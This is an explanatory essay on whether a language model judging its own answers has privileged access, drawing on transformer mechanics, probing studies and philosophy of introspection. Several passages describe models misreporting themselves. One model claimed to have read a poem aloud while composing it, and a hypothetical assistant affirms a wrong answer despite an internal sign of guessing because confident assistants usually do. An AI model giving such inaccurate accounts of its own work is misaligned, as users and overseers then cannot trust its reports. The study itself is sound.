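# Does a Language Model Have Privileged Access When It Judges Its Own Output?

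## What a model has to go on when it judges its own output

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict how a text continues, and it answers questions by predicting an answer piece by piece. The same program can also assess answers, including its own. Developers use these judgments to find errors, to decide when to pass a question to an expert, and to guide further training. How far to trust a model's judgment of its own answer depends partly on whether the model has information about the answer that nobody else has, or only the text that any reader could see.

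Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney". (The capital is Canberra.) The user asks "Is that right?" and the model replies "No". The user then gives the question and answer to another company's model, asks the same thing, and gets the same reply. The first model is a self-judge, a model that evaluates its own output. The second is an outside judge, which evaluates that output from the same text. The self-judge may have used information that only it had, such as a trace of how weakly it favoured "Sydney" when it wrote the word. Or it may have read the question and answer and compared them with what it has learned about Australia, which is all the outside judge could do.

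One explanation is that the model has privileged access, meaning a way of knowing its own states that is more reliable than any method others could use with similar effort. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a person who can tell that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. The rival explanation is that the model needs only public information, meaning what anyone can learn from the prompt and the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, lists privileged access among the field's core hypotheses, with evidence for and against it.

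Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, turned the Sydney case into a large experiment. They showed a model a question and an answer, asked for just "yes" or "no", and took the probability the model gave to "yes" as its confidence. The task has the same form whoever wrote the answer, and they saw no obvious reason why a judge should do better because it has the same weights as the writer. Whether there could be such a reason depends on what the model contains when it is asked the question.

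### How a transformer writes and rereads text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then processes the tokens using its weights, a very large set of numbers that are determined by training and don't change while people use the model.

The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state. Each layer adds two things to it. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, who leave out some rescaling steps for simplicity,

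$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the hidden states after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ for the states after attention has made its addition. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each position separately. Attention brings in information from other positions. At position $t$ it computes

$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{tj} v_j,$$

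a weighted average of vectors $v_j$ that it derives from the states of tokens 1 to $t$. The sum stops at $t$. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, describe the device that stops it: a mask sets the attention scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so that their weights come out as zero. A token's hidden state can take in what stands to its left and nothing that stands to its right.

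At the last position, the model turns the top layer's state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. "Sydney" might get 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.4. A sampling step draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The process then repeats for the next token.

A language model reads text with the same computation it uses to generate text, except that it doesn't sample a next token. When a user asks "Is that right?", the model runs those tokens through the same layers and can attend to everything earlier in the conversation. It has no separate machinery for judging. It also keeps no record between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a language model as a memory-less function, $f(p) \rightarrow a$, in which anything that should carry over from an earlier call has to be in the new prompt $p$.

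Attention in each layer reads the states that the layer below has produced, so later tokens never read the top layer's state, which determines the output probabilities. A model that wrote "Sydney" with a probability of 0.5 can later use the word and the intermediate states that led to it, but not the probability itself. To report that it had been unsure, it would have to work this out from the intermediate states.

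### Probes, AUC and calibration

Researchers can examine a model's hidden states without asking the model about them, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the states. To build a probe for correctness, they record the model's hidden states on many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and train the classifier to predict the marks from the states.

This research often uses two measures, AUC and calibration. AUC here is the chance that a predictor scores a random right answer above a random wrong one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. When a model is well calibrated, answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

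A judge can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Xiao and colleagues tested judges on attempts by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to translate questions into database queries. An untrained judge's probability of "yes" had an AUC of 0.891, so it ranked right answers above wrong ones quite reliably. But its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and success, was 0.352, so the probability can't be taken at face value. A judge trained on a record of which of that model's answers had been right had nearly the same AUC, 0.901, and a calibration error of 0.028.

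### What each judge holds

A judge can stand in several relations to the model that wrote the answer, and they differ in what the judge has at hand.

| Who judges | The text | The writer's weights | The writer's hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model in the same conversation | yes | yes | yes, in storage |
| The same model in a fresh conversation | yes | yes | only if it recomputes them |
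| A different model with the text only | yes | no | no |
| A different model that can also read the hidden states | yes | no | yes, as numbers it must learn to interpret |

If an experiment compares a model in its own conversation with a different model that sees the text, a gap between them could come from either the weights or the stored states, since the judges differ in both. Having the same model judge the text in a fresh conversation helps separate the two, because only the stored states are removed. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, tested all three arrangements by asking models to guess a setting of their own sampling step, and found no advantage for the model judging itself.

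Giving an outside judge access to the model's hidden states, most simply by using a probe, shows what information the model could have used to judge itself, though it may well have used none of it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) altered models' internal computations, then compared the model's own report with a probe and with an observer that saw only the text. The probe detected the alterations with 75% to 95.8% accuracy, and the main failure was in turning the internal state into a verbal report.

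A probe can also seem to have found private information when it is using information visible in the answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that probes on the writing model's internal states seemed to predict whether its written conclusions were correct. The paper then tested a crude baseline that used ten features of the visible answer, such as length, format and completeness. For a 4-billion-parameter model under strict marking, the baseline scored an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. These models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-conclusions, which any reader could see. The result doesn't rule out private information in the hidden states, but a study without such a baseline can't show whether a probe relies on it.

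A verdict also doesn't count as introspection just because it depends on hidden states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that every computation in a language model runs over hidden states. Nobody calls it introspection when a model uses its hidden states to classify a film review as hostile.

### Why a copy recomputes the same states

The model stores hidden states that a reader of the transcript does not have. These states aren't private to the model, though, because a second copy with the same weights will compute the same ones if it is given all the same tokens from the start, including the instructions, question and answer. This can be proved one layer at a time, starting from the bottom.

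Before the first layer, the state at position $t$ depends only on the token there and its place in the sequence. Now suppose that at some layer every state up to position $t$ depends only on tokens 1 to $t$ and the weights. Attention in the next layer combines only those states, because the mask blocks later positions, and the MLP then works on position $t$ alone. So the next layer's states also depend only on tokens 1 to $t$ and the weights, and the same argument applies at every layer up to the top. For a given text, the states are therefore the same whether a user typed a token or the model sampled it. The random draw affects them only by deciding which token enters the text.

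*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) starts from this dependence on the preceding text, and everyday engineering relies on it. As *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains, the vectors that attention needs from earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so software can store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. In *KV-LTM*, Kfir and Kfir (2026) propose keeping such caches for months of conversations with a personal assistant. They state as a lemma that restoring a cached session and adding a question is mathematically identical, under ideal arithmetic, to reading the whole session afresh, provided that the complete token sequence, the weights, the position numbers and the attention masks are the same. In their design the text is the real record and the cache only saves time, since anyone who has the weights can recompute the cache from the text. They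 estimate that a year of caches for one user would, for most of the models they considered, fill between 0.34 and 3.6 terabytes, compared with about 49 megabytes for the text.

Given a model's weights, a text determines its hidden states, and the hidden states also determine the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for almost all possible weights, different texts produce different hidden states at the last token, and that ordinary training preserves this property. They searched for exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models and found none. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a text from its hidden states. It tries vocabulary tokens one at a time at the first position until the computed state matches the observed one, then moves to the next position with the recovered text as its prefix.

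A self-judge's "private" information is unavailable to other models, which lack its weights, but available to copies of itself. Any advantage must come from how these particular weights process a text, though that advantage could still be large. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) divides a hidden state into a public part, which any model can represent, such as the subject area of a question, and a private part, such as whether this model's attempt to retrieve a fact succeeded. A judge without access to the weights can only guess at the private part. A copy that never wrote the answer has this information as soon as it has read the same tokens, and a researcher can get it by running the copy and attaching a probe.

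### Where the recomputation breaks down

Ordinary use often violates the lemma's conditions. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and the service may then delete it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, describes conversations in which input and output tokens carry over from step to step but reasoning tokens do not. The hidden states behind the answer depended on that reasoning, so when the model rereads its answer without it, it computes different states. If a user then asks how it reached the answer, the model has no more access to the deleted text than an outside judge does, and a judge with a saved copy of the reasoning would have more information than the model.

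Changing the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation, has a similar effect, because every later state depends on it. Quoting an answer does too. If a researcher pastes an answer into a fresh conversation below the words "Here is an answer to check", the weights stay the same but the preceding text changes, so the answer's tokens get different hidden states from those they had when the answer was written. Only an exact replay reproduces the original states. Kfir and Kfir caution that even then the states match only within a tolerance, because arithmetic on real hardware can vary slightly between runs.

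Tampering with a model's hidden states can put information in its cache that the text and weights do not determine, and that a copy of the model cannot recover by rereading the transcript. *Latent Introspection* (2026) did this by adding a vector to the hidden states while the model processed one passage, then removing it before asking the model about it.

The sampling temperature is an odd case, because the hidden states never contained it. Temperature is a number $T$ by which the sampling step divides the scores $z_i$ before it turns them into probabilities:

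$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ is applied after the network has computed its scores for the next token. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 0.88 at $T = 1$, 0.73 at $T = 2$ and 0.98 at $T = 0.5$. The temperature affects only which tokens are sampled, and any reader can see those in the text. A copy of the model might estimate better than a different model how unlikely the chosen tokens were, but it would still be inferring the temperature from the text.

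### What the question is about

Whether Sydney is the capital of Australia does not depend on anything inside the model that makes the claim. The same is true, though more open to dispute, of whether an essay is good or a piece of advice is safe. The model's hidden states may hold evidence about whether its output is right, if the model tends to be less certain when it is wrong. But a model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood will write it with no sign of uncertainty and find nothing wrong when it rereads it. An outside judge that knows the truth can correct the error from the text alone.

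The questions "How sure were you?" and "How did you arrive at that?" are both about the model. The weights and the preceding text determine the probability of "Sydney" exactly, whether or not Sydney is the capital. The model may have arrived at that answer by retrieving a stored association, copying a word from the prompt, or choosing the city that its training text mentions most. The weights contain the facts relevant to both questions, while an outside judge with only the text has to infer them. The model's process is harder to report or check than its confidence, because no single number in the network records it.

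A small change of wording can change what an experiment tests. In their main version, Xiao and colleagues show the judge an answer and ask whether it is correct, so general knowledge helps a great deal. In another version, they remove the answer and ask whether a named model will respond correctly, which is partly a question about that model. They made the change so that a judge with better general knowledge could no longer win by knowing the answer.

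## Philosophical accounts of privileged access

Most philosophers think that people know their own minds better than others can, but they disagree about how. Their explanations lead to different expectations for a model that has just written "Sydney" and must decide whether that answer is right.

Philosophers have meant many different things by privileged access. Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, starts from a traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. He then distinguishes several claims about people's beliefs about their own current mental states, each of which rules out a different kind of failure.

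| Claim | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Infallibility | Believing that you are in a state when you are not |
| Omniscience, or "self-intimation" | Being in a state without knowing it |
| Incorrigibility | Anyone else showing that you are mistaken |
| Self-warrant | Holding such a belief without justification |

Alston describes a mother who keeps her daughter at home and sincerely says that she only wants to protect her. In fact, she fears that the daughter will become a rival, and hides this from herself. The case counts against the first three claims because she has a desire that she doesn't know about, and other people may be able to show that her account is wrong. Even for sensations, where error seems less likely, Byrne and Paul (2015), in the course notes *Armstrong et al. on inner sense*, offer the hypochondriac who complains of sore feet as an everyday counterexample to infallibility.

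Alston thought self-warrant was the easiest claim to defend, because it allows for mistakes. He distinguished 34 versions of privileged access by varying how strictly each claim holds. He also described a fallback for anyone who gives up on necessary truths here, which is that people's reports of their own states are in fact more reliable than other people's estimates of them. The claim that a self-judge has privileged access is close to this modest one, so showing that models make mistakes about themselves doesn't refute it.

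Two other ideas, social authority and peculiar access, are easy to confuse with reliability. On a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) traces to readings of Wittgenstein, a person who says "I believe that it's raining" has social authority because our linguistic customs require us to defer to them, whether or not they are in a better position to know. Peculiar access is the philosopher Alex Byrne's term for having a method that works only in one's own case. *Introspection and Evidence* gives the example of an itch. I learn about your itch from your scratching, your insect bite or your word, but I need none of these to learn about mine. A method that only I can use might still be unreliable. A model that consults its own stored states has peculiar access to them, but it takes an experiment to find out whether this improves its judgments.

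### Inner sense

David Armstrong held that the mind monitors itself by a "self-scanning process". The process takes a mental state as input and produces a representation of it, roughly as eyesight takes in a tree and produces a belief about it. The person needn't understand the process or have reasons to trust it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of this view generally hold that the resulting belief counts as knowledge because the process is reliable. William Lycan later defended a similar view.

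Inner sense is attractive mainly because it treats self-knowledge as an ordinary causal process, so one theory can cover knowledge of our own minds and of external objects such as trees. It also implies that our access is privileged only because each person's inner scanner happens to be connected to their own mind. Armstrong accepted that one person's scanner could in principle connect to another person's mind. That is fanciful for people, but researchers do something like it whenever they attach a probe to a model's hidden states.

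Sydney Shoemaker objected that if inner sense is like sight, a rational person could lack it. Such a "self-blind" person might watch themselves take an aspirin without realizing they were in pain. Shoemaker thought this impossible for a rational creature that has the concept of pain. Amy Kind replied that even if every rational creature knows its own mind, it may do so through inner sense. The objection is weaker still for language models, because nobody has shown that a program must be able to report its own states in order to answer questions well. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* suggests that models can be partly self-blind, since a probe detected alterations that the models reported poorly.

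If a model has something like inner sense, it should have an advantage as a self-judge, because being able to tell whether its retrieval of a fact had gone well would give it evidence that the text doesn't contain. Singh and colleagues caution that a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold could be very accurate without representing the state as a state of its own. This matters for whether a model introspects in a strong sense, but much less for whether it can catch its own errors, since a threshold rule might do that perfectly well.

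### Looking at the world instead

Gareth Evans noticed that people often answer questions about their beliefs without looking inward. A person asked "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" thinks about armies and governments, just as they would if asked "Will there be a third world war?" Philosophers call this transparency, because the person looks through the belief to what it is about.

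In the first half of Byrne and Boyle (2011), *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, Byrne treats the procedure as an inference:

$$\frac{p}{\text{I believe that } p}$$

Byrne argues that anyone who infers "I believe that $p$" from $p$ reaches a true conclusion, because nobody can infer anything from a premise without believing it. This holds even though the inference looks like a terrible argument, since $p$ can be true without the person believing it. Byrne calls the pattern strongly self-verifying. It works even when $p$ is false and the person has no good reason to believe it. For example, someone who trusts a fortune-teller may believe that they will meet a beautiful stranger, and can know that they believe this even if no stranger is coming.

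The pattern also explains why the method works reliably only for one's own beliefs. If I infer from "it will rain" that André believes it will rain, I will often be wrong. The method requires only the ability to think about the world and draw a conclusion, not a scanner directed at one's own mind.

The main difficulty is that looking at the world may change what one believes. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, argues that the method can create a new belief instead of revealing an old one. Byrne accepts part of this and doesn't claim that a person can discover what they believed earlier by examining the evidence now. Matthew Boyle objects instead that the inference won't seem reasonable to the person making it, because the truth of $p$ is generally no sign that they believe $p$.

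A model that follows Evans's procedure answers "Do you believe that Sydney is the capital?" by considering whether Sydney is the capital. An outside judge considers the same question and will do better if it knows more about Australia. Gertler's point also applies to the model's reply, because a "No" may be a new judgment that reveals little about the model's state when it wrote "Sydney".

### Making up one's mind

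Richard Moran agrees that people answer questions about their beliefs by considering the world, but he denies that this is a way of collecting evidence about themselves. He thinks a person who asks "Do I believe this?" is usually deciding what to believe. They have authority over the answer because it is up to them what they believe, and they are responsible for the belief. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2003) quote his complaint that many theories of self-knowledge describe something that "could just as well be a third-person phenomenon".

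As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument, nobody could think rationally without a right to assume that their reasons shape their beliefs. If I have that right, I may treat my conclusion about the reasons for $p$ as settling whether I believe $p$. My statement that I believe $p$ is then more like a promise than an observation. Victoria McGeer similarly argues that people are good at predicting their own behaviour partly because they can act to make the prediction come true.

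Byrne objects that most beliefs don't require making up one's mind. An American who says "I believe that Obama was born in Hawaii" recalls a fact without deliberating. Moran's account also faces a more general problem. Knowledge normally depends on the thing known, as my knowledge of where my dog is depends on where the dog is. In Moran's account, the person's decision determines the belief, so its defenders have to explain why control over a state should amount to knowledge of it.

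If a model could commit itself in this way, which many philosophers would dispute, the user could learn from its "Yes, that's right" what it will maintain in the rest of the conversation, and could hold it to that. But the user would have no more reason to think that Sydney is the capital. A model can easily stand by a wrong answer, and one that did so consistently would be a worse judge than one that dropped its answer at the first good objection.

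### Reading oneself as one reads others

In 1949, Gilbert Ryle argued that people learn about themselves in much the same way as they learn about others, except that each of us has been present for more of our own behaviour. We also overhear our own silent monologues, which Ryle compared to eavesdropping. Peter Carruthers proposes a modern version of this idea, in which a single "mindreading" system that evolved for understanding other people also interprets oneself. It combines sensory information, including inner speech, with what the person knows about the situation to reach a judgment such as "I'm annoyed".

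A good argument for this view starts from what beliefs and desires are. Wanting a child, for instance, involves tendencies to act, feel and reason in certain ways, and nobody can observe a tendency by looking inward. Krista Lawlor imagines a woman who stands beside her son's crib and finds herself thinking "have another". She can't tell from the words whether she really longs for another child or is only daydreaming. She may have to picture a newborn in her arms, notice that she feels happy, and conclude that she wants another.

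Critics answer that this view makes people seem oddly detached from their own opinions, since they would have to work out from the evidence whether they believe, for example, that it's snowing. Defenders allow that knowing one's own mind differs from knowing someone else's, because people can interpret their own thoughts and feelings, including ones that nobody else can observe. Ryle himself conceded that he could not overhear another person's silent conversations.

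Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone with the transcript can read it. On the interpretive view, a model judging its own output should do no better than an outside judge that has the same text and understands it equally well. Either judge should do better only when it has text the other lacks, such as deleted reasoning.

### How people explain their own choices

The best-known evidence for the interpretive view comes from psychology. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one of their studies, shoppers compared identical articles of clothing in a row and chose the rightmost about four times as often as the leftmost. The shoppers said they had chosen on quality, and when asked, they denied that position could have mattered.

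The review also covered a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Most found the solution within 45 seconds of seeing the experimenter brush against a cord and set it swinging, but fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord when he pressed them about how they had solved it. In another experiment, people took a placebo after hearing that it would cause palpitations, and then tolerated four times as much electric shock as others did. Only three of twelve connected this with the pill.

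These results show that people misidentify causes, but not that they explain themselves as a stranger would. To test that, Nisbett and Wilson compared participants' explanations with strangers' guesses. In one study, participants memorised word pairs before answering apparently unrelated questions. Learning "ocean" and "moon", for example, made them more likely to answer Tide when asked to name a detergent. Outside observers then guessed which word pairs would affect which answers. Their guesses did not correlate with the real effects, but they correlated strongly with the participants' own guesses about what had influenced them.

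In another study, participants read a file about a job applicant called Jill and rated her. The experimenters varied five facts about her between versions of the file to measure how much each one changed the ratings, and asked participants how much each fact had influenced them. PsyBlog's *Our Minds Are Black Boxes* reports that participants were poor at judging what had influenced their ratings of Jill's sympathy, likeability and flexibility, and that on more than half of the judgments they got even the direction of the influence wrong. Observers who were told only what kinds of facts were involved gave much the same account as the participants. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were drawing on shared theories about what usually influences people.

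The comparison is strong evidence against privileged access in these cases, because participants with a private source of information should have been more accurate than the observers. But both groups did badly, so their agreement doesn't show whether people have an advantage on questions they answer well. Critics also objected to the statistics in several of the studies, and a reanalysis of the Jill data found evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

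Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly gave them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Many didn't notice the switch and explained a choice they hadn't made. These explanations were similar in emotion, detail and confidence to the ones people gave for their real choices. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, reports a version with jam and tea, in which shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they detected no more than half.

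People can also make the opposite error. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people who reached the outcome they wanted through an incorrect action rejected that outcome, often with very high confidence. They seem to have trusted their memory of the movement they had planned over the face in front of them.

In 2002 Timothy Wilson wrote that the 1977 paper had been wrong about responses with conscious causes, to which people do have privileged access. The paper's experiments concern why people did something, and such processes seem to be harder to know than current states. A person can be ignorant of the causes of a choice while knowing that they are in pain or thinking about lunch.

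Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people can reliably judge even their current experience. He suspects that these judgments largely follow their judgments about the world, which he considers more secure. He and the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who is more optimistic, worked through one set of detailed reports together and still disagreed about how far to trust them. This is partly because scientists have few independent ways to check such reports. A brain scan can identify pain only because earlier subjects said when they were in pain. A model's verdict on its own answer doesn't raise this problem, because researchers can check in an atlas whether Sydney is Australia's capital. The problem returns when they ask the model how sure it felt, though they can at least compare its report with its hidden states.

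### Authority about belief and authority about truth

A speaker is the best authority on what she believes, but that does not make her an authority on whether the belief is true. Evans observed that she answers "Do I believe that Sydney is the capital?" by answering "Is Sydney the capital?", and it can seem to follow that she has special authority on the second question as well as the first. People who assume that a model is the best judge of its own answer, because only it has access to its own reasoning, make a similar inference.

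The argument is plausible because, from the speaker's own point of view, the two questions can't get different answers. It would be absurd to say "Sydney is the capital, but I don't believe that it is." But in Byrne's inference, believing the premise $p$ makes only the conclusion, "I believe that $p$", true. It doesn't make $p$ true. All of Alston's 34 versions likewise concern statements in which people ascribe mental states to themselves, and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is not such a statement.

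The argument still fails if we add the premise that the speaker's beliefs about capitals are usually true. The fact that she believes something is then evidence for it, but her listeners have the same evidence once she has said what she believes. Similarly, every reader can see from a model's answer which city it chose, so a model judging its own answer gains nothing from knowing that it chose Sydney.

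A self-judge could benefit from information about how weakly it favoured Sydney, which the answer doesn't show. The transparency account is least helpful here, because critics doubt that it extends to beliefs held with less than full confidence. Looking at the world may produce a verdict on Sydney, but it doesn't obviously reveal how strong an earlier leaning was. A self-judge would need something closer to Armstrong's scanner to get this information.

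Even a working scanner would help only as far as the model's confidence tracks the truth. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 60 are right. An internal sign of weak retrieval accompanies 28 of the 40 wrong answers and 12 of the 60 right ones. A self-judge that read the sign perfectly and rejected every answer that carried it would give 76 correct verdicts (28 rejections and 48 acceptances). If it misread the sign a quarter of the time, it would average 63, hardly better than the 60 it would get by accepting everything. An outside judge that couldn't read the sign but knew enough to assess 85 of the answers correctly would do better in either case, even though the self-judge has real privileged access to its own state.

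### Whether models can introspect at all

Some philosophers reject the comparison with human self-knowledge. Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that introspection takes time and so needs a subject who persists while it happens. Each step of a conversation with a model is a separate event, perhaps in a different data centre, and on this view only a written record connects the steps. Memories and intentions connect the stages of a person's life much more richly. Zakharova compares a model's statement "I feel uncertain" to a fictional character's diary, which can be full of introspection although the character doesn't exist.

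Zakharova anticipates one answer, that a subject might exist for a single run of the network and introspect during it. The claim about the written record also needs qualifying, because stored hidden states connect the steps within a conversation too. A critic could reply that a copy of the model could rebuild anything they add from the text. But this dispute doesn't settle which judge is more accurate, because a system with no self could still detect its own errors better than any outsider.

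Zakharova's second argument is that models guessing their own sampling temperature lack immunity to error through misidentification. A person who feels hungry has this immunity, and can't sensibly wonder, in Shoemaker's words, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" The models judge from the style of the text, and they could judge another system's text in the same way. Zakharova compares this to asking a person to read a paragraph they wrote about elephants and work out whether they were anxious at the time, which anyone could try with anyone's paragraph.

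This describes the temperature task well, where the hidden states never contained the answer, but a model's other reports may have a different basis. Attention reads only the model's own stored states, so a report that depended on them could hardly be about another system's states by mistake. The model could still be wrong about who wrote the words, since a token leaves the same states whether the model sampled it or a person typed it. Philosophers also disagree about how much immunity shows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some deny it is a genuine feature of self-consciousness, while others accept that it is but find it elsewhere too.

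Zakharova also objects that definitions of introspection devised for AI are too broad, since they include many systems that monitor and regulate themselves but plainly don't introspect. This is a fair objection to using the word "introspection", but it leaves open whether self-monitoring gives a model information that an outside judge lacks.

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* raises doubts that bear more directly on accuracy. Models learn mostly by predicting text that others wrote, and examining their own states would seldom help them do this. Even if training produced one introspective ability, it need not produce others, because the parts of a network that extract one kind of information may be useless for another. The essay grants that a sense of uncertainty could help a model give truthful answers, but argues that this doesn't require anything as robust as introspection. A model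 judging its own output may therefore need only a usable signal of uncertainty to catch errors, and training on problems with checkable answers might help it develop one.

The essay's last doubt is whether a model connects the word "I" with its own states. It has little reason to, since most of the first-person text it has read came from somebody else. It may predict the assistant's next line as it would predict a stranger's comment in an online discussion, from what such a speaker would probably say. Such a model could have a clear internal sign that "Sydney" was a guess and still answer "Yes, that's right" because confident assistants usually do.

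## How to test whether a self-judge knows more

An internal sign of guessing is useful to a user only if it makes the model's verdicts more accurate than those the user could get elsewhere. Suppose a model marks 1,000 of its own answers and 90% of its verdicts are right. If 850 of the answers were correct, a judge that approved everything would score 85%. Another company's model might also score 90%, or 95%, on the same answers. The self-judge's score alone doesn't show whether it used private information or was good at the subject, so the experiment needs an outside judge that marks the same items. Nisbett and Wilson's observers served this purpose in their studies of people.

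The meaning of a tie between the two judges depends on their scores. Suppose half the answers are right and both judges score about 50%. Neither has found any usable information, perhaps because there was none or because the question failed to elicit it. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes an extreme case from psychology, in which a person who performs at chance on a two-choice task can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones because the right ones are lucky guesses. An outside judge who knows the subject matter can tell them apart. A tie near chance is a reason to trust neither judge, but private information may still exist.

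If both judges score 99%, public information was enough for nearly every item. The self-judge may have private information as well, but the test leaves no room for it to show. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, dealt with this by dropping the grammar questions on which nearly all their models agreed, which left 294 of 1,048 sentence pairs. Ashuach and colleagues also report the self-judge's lead as a share of the room that the best outside judge leaves:

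$$\frac{a_{\text{self}} - a_{\text{outside}}}{1 - a_{\text{outside}}}.$$

On this scale, a lead of 85% to 80% and a lead of 97% to 96% both close a quarter of the gap to 100%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) rescales in the same way to measure how much a model's explanations help others predict it. The paper warns that the result is unstable when the denominator is small, because a few lucky items can then change it a lot.

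A tie in the middle of the range is more informative, provided that there was something private to know. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimated how much there was. They asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. For each model and test they calculated

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2,$$

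where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and $c$ is the best correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. The result is the share of reliable variation that is specific to the model. It was about 0.04 for which subjects a model finds hard, and as high as 0.97 for some tests of how models follow policies when they act as agents. A model that fails to beat outsiders at predicting which subjects it finds hard has missed very little, because there was hardly anything about itself to know.

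### A lightweight definition and a strict one

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a definition they call lightweight. A model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model, and if a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The definition doesn't require the model to know more about itself than anyone else does.

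Comșa and Shanahan try the definition on two examples from Google's Gemini models. In the first, a model wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. It could not have done this, and they conclude that it was imitating how human writers talk about their work. In the second, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its sampling temperature was high or low. It wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" at a low temperature and answered "low", then wrote about relentless hordes stampeding for love at a high temperature and answered "high". They accept this as introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence's style, and the model's reasoning about that style led to its report.

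Every step in that chain after the first is in the text for anyone to read. Comșa and Shanahan acknowledge that any model could continue another model's conversation as if it had been the speaker from the start. To reduce the problem, they asked for the sentence and the verdict in a single response. But a researcher can just as easily give another model part of a response and have it continue from there.

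Song and colleagues reject the lightweight definition with a counterexample. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the reading. The person correctly reports a fever. The definition counts this as introspection because the report is accurate and was caused by the person's bodily state, but the person only read a thermometer that anyone in the room could have read.

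Under their own stricter definition, a process counts as introspection in AI if it yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process needn't be perfectly reliable. A model that writes some text and infers its temperature from the style doesn't qualify, because a third party can prompt the model and make the same inference with no more computation. A model that could read the temperature from its internal configuration would qualify if an outsider needed a computationally intensive probe to find it. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could gauge its uncertainty by writing several answers and comparing them. They would count this as introspection, but it fails the stricter definition because anybody can collect and compare the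 answers.

The limit on effort is essential because an outsider who has the weights could find out anything about the model with unlimited effort. But taken literally, the definition lets the outsider ask the model for its verdict and copy it with almost no extra effort, so no model could ever pass. For the comparison to make sense, the outsider has to reach its own verdict.

In *Introspective Interpretability* (2026), MIT researcher Belinda Li says that a model has privileged access to itself if its account of itself is more faithful than another model's account of it. Both models must have equivalent resources for training and for answering, and the other model must be able to see the first one's inputs and outputs. The other model may use its resources to run the first and study what it does, so the first can't demonstrate privileged access merely by simulating itself and observing the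 result. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea by training several models to explain the internals of one of them. Another of the models was nearly nine times as large as the one being explained.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* uses a much weaker outsider, who knows only the texts that go into and come out of the model. The choice of outsider can decide the result of the test. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which other researchers trained models to have random preferences among products and then asked the models to report them. An outsider could not have known a model's preferences from a single conversation, but could have estimated them by collecting many of its choices.

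When the task is to judge answers, a fair outsider to compare with the self-judge is a model of similar size that reads the same text and has had the same training in grading. If only a far larger model can match the self-judge, the self-judge may well have privileged access in the cost-matched sense. But a user who can afford the larger model can use it instead without losing anything.

### The temperature experiment

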